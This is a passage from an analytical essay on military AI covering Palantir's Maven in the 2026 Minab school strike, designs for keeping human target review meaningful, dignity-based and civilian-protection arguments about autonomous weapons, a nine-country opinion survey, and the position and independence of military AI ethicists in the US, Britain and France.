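AI's role is much less certain. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The base had probably been on a target list the armed forces had compiled over decades, and people would have reviewed it again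 a day or two before the strike. Albergotti suggests that software comparing old and new satellite images could have caught the error.

Bloomberg later reported that Maven had played a larger role, according to a summary by EconoTimes. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site.

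These accounts are more compatible than their headlines make them seem. People made the wrong entry and didn't correct it, and software may then have moved it quickly onto a strike list. If so, it was people who mistook a school for a barracks, and Maven passed their error on to others who had little time to notice it.

The sources disagree more about what the reviewers did wrong. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency". *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, says that some staff expected Maven to flag stale information and that it did not.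 In this version, staff took the lack of a warning as reassurance. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from software other than Maven, but only the Pentagon's records can establish that. Anonymous officials may also have reasons to blame either a contractor or their colleagues. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data.

The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person could have made it without any means of discovering the mistake. According to Erfan, an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Central Command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Whoever approved the target may therefore have lacked time, information and independent advice, and leaders rather than software were responsible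 for most of that.

### Tired people and consistent machines

Removing the software would not ensure careful judgment. When the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system was more accurate than the crew. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The US Navy's investigation supports a slightly weaker claim, that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while frightened sailors reported that it was descending towards them.

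Anger and exhaustion also affect how people treat civilians. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, soldiers and marines with high levels of anger or combat exposure were nearly twice as likely as others to report having mistreated civilians. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Fukai Sanchez Miguel Castro, 2026) points out that drone pilots, though far from the battlefield, also suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which make them react more slowly and make more mistakes. Software does not experience anger, fatigue, distress or mental overload.

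The example of the thousand objects also supports using the software. Without it, the reviewer would have to examine all of them. At four minutes each, this would take her 67 hours instead of four and a half, and with the same catch rate she would wrongly approve about 25 objects instead of one. This comparison assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If both tend to misidentify the same objects, the software will help her less.

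Whether machines do better than people depends on the task. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since, so today's software may perform quite differently, but the drop in bad conditions is a reason to test any system where it will be used. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability depends on who is using it and where. The useful comparison is therefore between soldiers using autonomous weapons and soldiers using ordinary ones.

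That comparison should count total harm as well as the error rate. If software halves the share of strikes that go wrong but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number that go wrong rises by half. A machine's lack of emotion also doesn't prevent errors caused by outdated database entries, which it will process like any others.

### Keeping review real

The most promising measures make reviewers check the evidence themselves. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that designs work best when they prompt people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. As in the aircraft experiments, a targeting program could hide its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded what she thinks the building is. This takes longer, so it suits planned strikes better than urgent ones.

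The reviewer also needs evidence the software did not use, or at least a recent picture and the date someone last confirmed the target. If CNN's sources are right, a warning that staff can click away is not enough. The program should block an out-of-date target until someone has verified it again, and a senior officer who overrides the block should have to sign the override in their own name.

Software can do part of the checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies passed to a human. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school in Minab. Palantir has reportedly since added functions to Maven for finding reasons to disqualify a target, and The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command now uses AI more widely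 to verify intelligence. This should help as long as the checking software draws on different data, because a comparison with the same wrong entry won't reveal the error.

Commanders also need to know how good their reviewers are. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images and record how many the screeners notice. An army could add known false targets to its target lists, with a safeguard that removes them before anyone can fire. It could then replace the invented 60% with a measured catch rate, and slow the flow of targets when that rate fell. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

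A reviewer must also be able to refuse a strike. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification to an impatient superior, reviewers will tend to approve. Civilian-harm specialists who report outside the strike cell could refuse with less risk to their careers, but the armed forces would have to employ enough of them.

None of these measures can give a Patriot crew more time. When an incoming missile leaves less time than a check would take, the real human decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode. The officer who makes it needs to know the system's false-alarm rate and how many friendly aircraft are in the area. The army should judge that officer's decision before it examines what the crew did in the minute they had.

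## Moral objections that accountability does not answer

Suppose an army has solved the problem of accountability. A named officer answers for every launch, and the army keeps full records and compensates anyone it harms by mistake. Its loitering munition finds an enemy sentry, matches him to its target profile and kills him. He was a lawful target, and the officer accepts responsibility for his death. Some critics think the army has still wronged him, because no human being considered whether he should die. Their opponents think an army would be wrong to refuse such a weapon if it spared more civilians.

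### The dignity argument

The critics' best-known advocates are Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Spelled out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a worth that objects lack, and even lawful killing must respect it.
2. Killing respects a person's worth only if somebody decides to kill that person.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a human target, nobody decides to kill that person.
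4. Killing by autonomous weapon therefore fails to respect its victims, however accurate it is.
5. States should prohibit it.

The first premise comes from Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody may treat a human being as a mere thing. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that programming a robot to kill a human treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". Sceptics say dignity is too vague a concept to be useful. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), by Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn who tested the West Point cadets), gives it a workable meaning: a high moral status that people have largely because they can govern their own lives, and that limits what others may do to them. In this sense the first premise is hard to deny, since the law already forbids soldiers to humiliate a prisoner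 whom they could lawfully have shot before capture.

The second premise is more doubtful. Heyns told CCW delegates in 2016 that machines reduce people to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report on a meeting of experts, explains that it matters not only whether people die in war, but also how and by what process. Sparrow reached a similar view in 2016 from Thomas Nagel's view that an attacker must treat the enemy as a person and not just as part of a situation. For Sparrow, this requires at least acknowledging what makes the enemy a legitimate target. But Lim's *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) points out that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

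One reason to accept the premise is that a person who decides can also decide not to kill. The ICRC notes that someone who sees a target matching the description may still hold fire for reasons beyond the law. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) retells an example from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004, Scharre's sniper team was watching the Afghan border when a girl of five or six approached with some goats, acting as a spotter for the Taliban. As Scharre understands the law, she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her.

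MacIntosh (2017) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that much of moral life consists of disciplining ourselves to follow rules, which machines could also follow, and that the highest ideals of law and morality require handing enforcement to machines. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but someone would have to think of each such exception beforehand, whereas Scharre's team recognised this one on the spot. Human discretion also has a drawback, since it allows soldiers to act out of revenge as well as mercy.

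### Artillery, mines and tank crews

The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow that his argument would also condemn weapons that almost everyone accepts. If respect requires a separate decision about every victim, most modern warfare is disrespectful, because gunners who shell a trench and crews who launch cruise missiles don't consider each victim individually.

A defender of the argument could weaken the second premise and require only that somebody decide to attack these people as a group, in a known place. Shelling an occupied trench would meet that requirement, but sending drones to kill whoever they find would not, because the person launching them may not know that anybody in particular is there. The sentry's case depends on whether the officer knew of his post or only sent the munition to search the area.

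Anti-personnel mines fail even this weaker test, because nobody chooses their victims. The widespread ban on them does little to confirm the premise, because the campaign against them was mainly about civilians who were killed or maimed, often years after a war. Few people argued that killing a soldier with a mine insults him, and anti-vehicle mines remain legal even though nobody chooses their victims either.

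Tank crews are a harder problem for the dignity argument. The ICRC observes that weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside them. If an autonomous munition destroys a tank, nobody has decided to kill its crew, and they have as much dignity as the sentry. Anyone who would ban autonomous attacks on people but allow them on tanks therefore needs a reason other than dignity. Accuracy is a good one, because software can recognise a tank more reliably than it can tell whether a man is surrendering.

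Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn campaigners against relying on the objection that these weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, because it would make weapons that can do so acceptable. They want campaigners to put dignity first. Better software could not remove that objection, but fewer people accept it. Sparrow himself conceded that its foundations are weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, though he thought them strong enough to support a ban. The comparison with artillery suggests only that there is a serious reason not to send weapons to hunt people whom nobody has identified even as a group, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

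### The duty to spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armies might have a duty to use autonomous weapons if the weapons could distinguish civilians from fighters better than soldiers do. He reasons that machines lack the anger and exhaustion that lead soldiers to harm civilians, and that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. Jenkins and Purves think that if sending soldiers would be permissible and sending machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is also consistent with respect. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* goes further and asks whether, if machines can reduce war's cruelty, "dehumanizing war is really a bad thing".

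Kahn develops the argument through three cases. In the first, an officer in a just war has to capture a position, and the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians. She also has machines that reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, and Kahn judges that she may send them. In the second, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities, and Kahn judges that she must send the machines. In the third, she also has a disciplined company, but the machines are even better at sparing civilians. Kahn thinks she must still choose the machines unless there is some reason against it.

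He accepts that this may express contempt for the enemy soldiers, but he holds that wrongs that damage a person's basic ability to live their own life, such as torture and slavery, matter far more than wrongs that only express disdain. He ranks failing to protect civilians with torture and slavery. That seems right, since few sentries would insist that a human make the decision to shoot them if a family in the next village had to die for it.

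But Kahn's cases leave out the option of using a machine and a human together. A machine that recognises civilians so well can also advise a human gunner or block her shot, and the army can require approval from both for each strike. A person who can only cancel the machine's strikes cannot add to the civilians it hits, though she may let some real targets escape. The duty to spare civilians is therefore a reason to remove her only where her approval would come too late or be jammed, and where the alternative, such as unguided artillery, is worse for civilians. The ICRC similarly argues that protecting one's own soldiers is rarely a reason to let a machine select targets, because remote-controlled weapons also keep them out of danger.

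Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians is a factual question, and answering it would take a demanding trial. Testers would have to compare the weapon with the best alternatives, including a weapon that has the same sensors but needs a person to approve each strike. The trial would also have to include realistic civilians, soldiers who surrender and an enemy who tries to fool the software.

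They would also need a lot of data. Suppose well-equipped human crews wrongly attack one civilian vehicle in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the weapon does better, it would have to get through about 3,000 independent test encounters with civilian vehicles without a mistake, because a weapon no better than the crews has about a 5% chance of doing that (0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). If it made one mistake, they would need about 4,700 encounters.

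Kahn wrote in 2022 that there were few if any settings where autonomous weapons could be expected to outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers at telling civilians from combatants. In 2018, the ICRC had noted that claims of reduced risk to civilians were contentious without supporting evidence. No army appears to have published a comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers at this task since. Until one does, Arkin's argument gives armies a reason to test the weapons, but not a duty to use them.

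### Losing moral skill

Even if the weapons passed, they might change the people who use them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this worry in 2015, drawing on the sociologist Harry Braverman, who had described how factories "deskilled" craftsmen by transferring their knowledge to machines. Vallor fears that armies could lose moral skill, the practised ability to see what a situation requires, in the same way. According to Hovd, she believes that soldiers acquire this skill only in real war, not in a classroom or a simulator. If machines do the fighting, their future supervisors will never have had that practice, and could be accountable for decisions they don't know how to make.

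Vallor's model of moral skill is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai. Thompson saw the killing and landed his helicopter between the troops and fleeing villagers.

Hovd doubts that war taught Thompson to do this. Thompson had grown up in a Georgia family that opposed racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd argues that military courage is ordinary courage in a military setting. If people could learn to judge war only from war itself, civilians would have no basis for overseeing their armed forces.

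This reply answers the strong claim that moral skill comes only from combat. The soldiers who carried out the massacre had been to war too. But a decent upbringing doesn't teach anyone to read a drone's video feed, so Vallor could still insist that some practice is needed. My Lai is also a problem for Arkin. Machines would not have killed the villagers out of rage, but they might have obeyed an order to kill them, and they would not have landed a helicopter between the soldiers and the villagers to stop the killing.

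In Hovd's own account, military virtue lies partly in the institution. Soldiers act through roles, rules and equipment, and changing these can make the same person less capable, much as changing the rules of basketball can make a star player ordinary. His example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Drones cost little and put no pilot at risk, so the United States could carry out many more strikes. Government lawyers defended the strikes as targeted and proportionate. Hovd objects that this defense left out the scale of the campaign and what it was like for civilians to live under armed aircraft. Every operator could have judged every strike well without anyone judging the campaign as a whole. He therefore expects deskilling more among leaders than among operators.

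If Hovd is right, the outcome depends on whether armies give somebody the job of looking at the total harm, the information to do it and a reason to speak up. Neither he nor Vallor measures moral skill, so deskilling is still a prediction. An army could test it by giving the same difficult cases to operators who have spent years approving a machine's choices and to operators who have made their own.

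### What people in nine countries accept

Sparrow also argued that what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention, as with the treatment of corpses, and that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill is deeply disrespectful.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides newer evidence on what people feel. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They also rated their agreement with several statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives the average ratings for three of the uses and for this statement.

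| Country | Analysing satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
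| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly put the middle at 3.5. People nevertheless agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions. Perhaps they accept exceptions to a rule they endorse. The wording may also have mattered, since the question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which some respondents may have pictured as vehicles rather than people.

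The averages probably overstate support somewhat, because people with strong moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating at all. Respondents could answer that they were unable to assess a use, and 28.5% in France did so for all six, compared with 6.6% in China.

Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support. Each additional point on the benefits scale was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, and each point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted overall support, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous system. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that rivals would use it, though a single survey cannot establish the cause.

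Earlier polls found more hostility. According to the ICRC, a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries found that 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. The questions and countries differed, so the gap may not reflect a change in opinion. The 2026 results are awkward for Sparrow's argument because they show strong agreement with his principle but no general revulsion at a weapon that seems to violate it.

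Even real revulsion would be a limited reason against using autonomous weapons. If a nation's soldiers thought it degrading to be shot by women, their enemy would not have to keep women out of combat. A harmless convention deserves some deference, but not if following it would lead to more civilian deaths. The opinions of likely victims may matter most here, and Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia or Israel. The ICRC also reports a 2015 poll of 1,000 people from 49 countries, in which 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than by an autonomous one.

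Public feeling has some place in law. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, protects people in war under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Lawyers disagree about whether this binds states or only guides them. The ICRC cautions that public opinion is not necessarily public conscience, which presumably also requires reasons and reflection. Governments can learn from polls which weapons they will have to justify to voters, but they cannot use the results as the justification. A rise in British support for the autonomous system from 3.89 to 5 next year would not answer the sentry's complaint.

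## The work and authority of military AI ethicists

Some armed forces employ or consult ethicists to help with questions that an opinion poll cannot settle, such as whether an officer should send a munition after the sentry. The ethicists' titles vary, many are not philosophers, and commanders and officials are generally free to ignore their advice.

### Five kinds of work

The munition from the tractor case could keep an ethicist busy from its design until the inquiry into the farmer's death.

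A military AI ethicist could start by working with the design team, when changes are easiest to make. She might ask why the training images include so few tractors, or object to a screen that makes a strike easier to approve than to refuse. In 2020, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, tried to spread this work. According to FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*, the center trained 15 people from different stages of AI development to bring an ethical perspective back to their own teams.

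A military AI ethicist could assess a munition before the army buys it. Testers measure how often it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and she would ask whether that rate is acceptable, who bears the risk and what the tests left out. The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff have built tools that help other officials make such assessments. DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews* (2024) described materials for checking weapons against Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles.

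A military AI ethicist would advise commanders on choices that the law leaves open. For example, a two-hour search and a six-hour search may both be lawful, even if the longer one endangers more farmers for little gain. She could also teach commanders and operators to notice such choices themselves. After a strike, she could take part in the investigation and ask why nobody had felt able to object, even if nobody had broken a rule. Public accounts of these jobs describe a lot of teaching and tool-building, but hardly any advice during operations.

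### Where the ethicist sits

| Position | What she can see | Who can end her work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded specialist | Designs and test data, often early | Her employer | She depends on the office whose projects she assesses |
| Uniformed ethicist or chaplain | Units, commanders and their plans | Superior officers | Superiors decide on promotion |
| Member of an advisory panel | What the ministry chooses to show | The ministry, by not calling meetings | Little time, and no part in decisions |
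| Outside critic | Published and leaked information | Nobody in the armed forces | Usually learns of a weapon after the main decisions |

David Barnes, chief AI ethics officer at the US Army's AI centre in Pittsburgh, comes from inside the service. He is a philosophy professor with a degree in aerospace engineering and operational experience, which few academics have. Speaking for himself, he told Identity Review that a commander who uses an AI system is responsible for it in the same way as for the people under his command, which is close to the army's own rule. Soldiers may trust an ethicist who has lived under that rule, but such an ethicist may be less inclined to ask whether anyone can command a munition that has no data link the way they would command a soldier. A chaplain can offer soldiers more confidentiality than an ethics officer can, but usually knows less about software.

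One person can hold two of these positions. Richard Moyes, whose campaign group brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into diplomacy, has sat on the British defence ministry's ethics panel alongside a senior technologist from the arms maker BAE Systems.

### The Pentagon's ethicist

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the defense secretary, spent a year drafting ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, describes two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts, two practical exercises with defence personnel and dozens of interviews. An internal working group, which included representatives of partner countries, met 13 times. The board recommended that the department's AI should be:

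- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the systems and their outcomes.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- *Traceable*: technical experts understand the systems and can audit their data and design.
- *Reliable*: each system has a well-defined domain of use, and testers check its safety and robustness there throughout its life.
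- *Governable*: the system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it misbehaves.

The department adopted a slightly reworded version in February 2020. An ethicist reviewing the munition would probably find the "reliable" principle most useful, because she could ask whether anyone had tested the munition on farmland at dusk. The "responsible" principle would help her less, since the word "appropriate" is as vague there as in the directive. The board also acknowledged that some principles may override others depending on the context, but it did not rank them.

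While the board was still working, the Joint AI Center decided to hire an ethicist. Route Fifty's *Help wanted* reports that the center's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, announced in September 2019 that he wanted "someone who has a deep background in ethics" to work with the department's lawyers. The year before, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. Shanahan said these events were not why he needed an ethicist, but admitted that the Pentagon should explain its use of AI better.

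The job went to Alka Patel, a lawyer with experience in banking and technology policy. Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020) quotes a spokesman as saying that Shanahan had always intended to hire a team. That is hard to reconcile with what Shanahan had said in September, though a team was a sensible idea. Lindsey Sheppard, an analyst at CSIS, said that finding all the necessary expertise in one person would be like "looking for a unicorn". She also wondered whether the new staff would be "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy".

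Patel left in October 2021 after 20 months, and the post stayed empty for nearly nine months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*. Her successor, Diane Staheli, had degrees in software engineering and human factors. Matthew Kuan Johnson, a philosopher, was acting chief by early 2024 and later became chief. A biography from PRECISE Industry Day, a university event, describes his team as the department's primary technical adviser on responsible AI. A later biography, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, puts more weight on AI assurance and red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws).

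The team never reached its planned size. A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible-AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog summary of the same audit, adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

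The AI office also lost rank in August 2025, when it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense and moved under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion. Shanahan, by then retired, thought the move signalled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that it would bring new technology to the battlefield faster. They may be right, but it also put the office's ethicists one level further from the people who could overrule a programme manager.

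The meaning of "responsible" also changed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the January 2026 strategy called for responsible AI to use models free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under that definition, accepting Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would make the military's use of AI less responsible.

Some of the work may have moved to other oversight bodies, which nine of the ten military organisations GAO surveyed had set up in their guidance or taken steps to set up. The department also agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing needs. But the public can no longer easily check what happens next. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*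 that its website now names only two officials, neither of them a chief of responsible AI. The Pentagon also would not confirm who runs Maven.

### Panels in Britain and France

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up its AI ethics panel in 2021, with members from universities, industry and campaign groups. The panel helped shape the ministry's AI principles but has no power to make decisions. The ministry's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020) made the panel's chair, the ministry's top civil servant, responsible for advising ministers. Ministers might therefore never hear of a member's objection unless the chair passed it on.

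The Ministry of Defence planned for its AI ethics advisory panel to meet frequently at first and then quarterly, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). Quarterly meetings alone would have made about 20 by the end of 2025, but the panel held its eleventh meeting that December, its first since February, according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The 2025 minutes also record that the ministry had not yet confirmed a future chair and that members asked to meet more often. In 2023, one member had told a House of Lords committee that members had only commented on drafts, and that in their 90-minute discussions "we did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023).

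The panel discussed substantial matters at its December meeting, where members urged the ministry to give people ways to disagree with a machine and discussed how to track the many small uses of AI that precede a targeting decision. In 2026, the campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry had since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". It gives no source, and the ethicists may still be members under the new name.

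France has a more public arrangement. Its defence ministry created an ethics committee of 18 civilian and military members in 2020, and in April 2021 the committee published its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. It advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons, meaning machines that could change their own rules of engagement without a human commander assessing the situation. It also advised France to permit weapons with more limited autonomy under certain conditions. Anyone can read and dispute the committee's reasons. But the defence minister, Florence Parly, had announced in 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine make life-and-death decisions, so the opinion mostly justified an existing policy.

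### Ethicists and legal advisers

Military lawyers have a stronger position than military ethicists, whom no treaty requires states to employ. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on IHL and on how to teach it to their troops. The United States has not ratified the protocol but also assigns lawyers to its commands, and an American statute forbids defence officials to interfere with their independent advice.

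Military lawyers, like ethicists, do not normally have a veto. A commander can reject legal advice, but risks prosecution if the strike turns out to be a crime, and the lawyer's warning may help to prove what the commander knew. Rejecting an ethicist's advice about a lawful strike carries no such risk. Despite the legal protection lawyers have, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force in February 2025 and said he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks.

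Suppose an ethicist tells a commander that the farmland search is too long, but he launches the munition anyway and it kills the farmer. If nobody wrote the advice down, she cannot show that she gave it. The commander can then say that nobody warned him, and he might add that an ethicist had reviewed the plan.

A veto would solve this, but it would make the ethicist partly responsible for every weapon she let through, and a commander could treat her approval as an excuse. It would also give an unelected official the power to stop a lawful operation.

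It would be better to require the ethicist to write down her advice on each new weapon and each major change in its use, and to require any official who rejects it to reply in writing. She could also take a serious disagreement to a more senior official. Her advice would not bind anyone, but investigators could see from the record who had accepted which risk. Consultation would have to be compulsory at fixed points, so that officials could not avoid the record by failing to consult her. This process suits purchases and planned operations, but it is too slow for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide.

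### Nine people left out of forty

A legal requirement to have an office does not help much if the department removes its staff. Congress required the Pentagon to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023. Its staff are not ethicists, but like ethicists they give advice that may delay or prevent a strike. The Intercept obtained the centre's unreleased annual report, dated April 2026, and reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of the year. The Pentagon had also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm.

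Two serving officials told The Intercept that the centre could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. Wes Bryant, its former head of civilian harm assessments, said the department kept it open mainly "to be able to say they are following the law". Bryant lost his job in the cuts, so he is not a neutral witness. But the staffing figures come from the Pentagon's own report, and its inspector general separately described civilian protection efforts in May as largely "inactive".

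The centre is still working and has developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to prepare civilian assessments by 97% in an army exercise. Several units have asked for it. The assistant may help a small team do more work, but the 97% figure does not measure whether the assessments were right.

The cuts coincided with a wider reduction of the federal workforce, so they do not prove that officials wanted to silence advisers. But they show that a statute can keep an office open without giving it influence. An ethicist would need protected staff, access to plans and the right to investigate, as well as a formal post.

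### Whether moral expertise exists

No test will show whether an ethicist was right about the sentry, whereas surgery can show that a radiologist's diagnosis was wrong. Philosophers who have studied autonomous weapons for years still disagree about banning them. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to remove ordinary biases either. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. A commander who simply does what an ethicist tells him also gives up the judgment for which the army holds him responsible.

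The philosopher Peter Singer defended moral expertise in 1972. He argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to collect the facts and think about them, is more likely than others to reach a sound conclusion. Disagreement about the hardest moral questions does not rule out such expertise, since physicists also disagree about the hardest questions in physics.

Singer is most convincing about errors that others can recognise once someone points them out. An ethicist can show a ministry that naming an accountable officer does not make that officer blameworthy, or that a 20-second review cannot do what the ministry claims. She has much less authority when she weighs the sentry's dignity against the lives of villagers, because a thoughtful officer might weigh them differently without being mistaken. Armed forces should therefore ask her for reasons rather than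 a certificate that a weapon is ethical.

### Independence and cover

Patel told FedScoop in 2020 that ethics was "not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down". British panel members similarly called ethics "an enabler". Critics can fairly ask what an ethicist is for if she never slows anything down. Her employer chooses her tasks and can end her contract. If the public hears that the armed forces consulted ethicists, but never that they changed a plan as a result, the consultation works as advertising. Filler's warning about a "moral car wash" also applies, since leaders may feel that the ethicist's approval excuses them from judging the weapon themselves.

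Ethicists who work inside the military have a good reply. An outsider would not have seen the munition's test data until long after the farmer died, if ever. Clear limits also help people act, because a commander who knows where a weapon is reliable can use it there with confidence. And people paid by the military can still be independent. The inspector general who criticised the Pentagon's civilian protection work is a Pentagon official, but has a legal mandate to investigate and to report to Congress.

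An ethicist's independence depends more on the terms of the job than on who pays for it. A fixed term helps, as does reporting to somebody other than the programme manager and being able to see classified tests. The best evidence of independence would be a list of cases in which the ethicist's advice delayed, changed or stopped a project. A ministry could at least publish how many recommendations it had received and rejected, without revealing secrets. Until it does, outsiders have little reason to be reassured by the fact that it employs ethicists.

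### Whether an opponent should take the job

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job at a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic man who will develop them faster. Williams thought that people who judge actions only by their results would conclude too quickly that George should accept, without considering that he would be acting against his deepest convictions.

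An ethicist who believes that autonomous weapons are wrong faces a similar choice. The case for accepting is that armies will buy the weapons anyway, and she may persuade an army to restrict a weapon's search area or add a radio link. Refusing may achieve little. Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven, but other contractors continued the work, and the project grew into the system that US forces used to choose targets in Iran.

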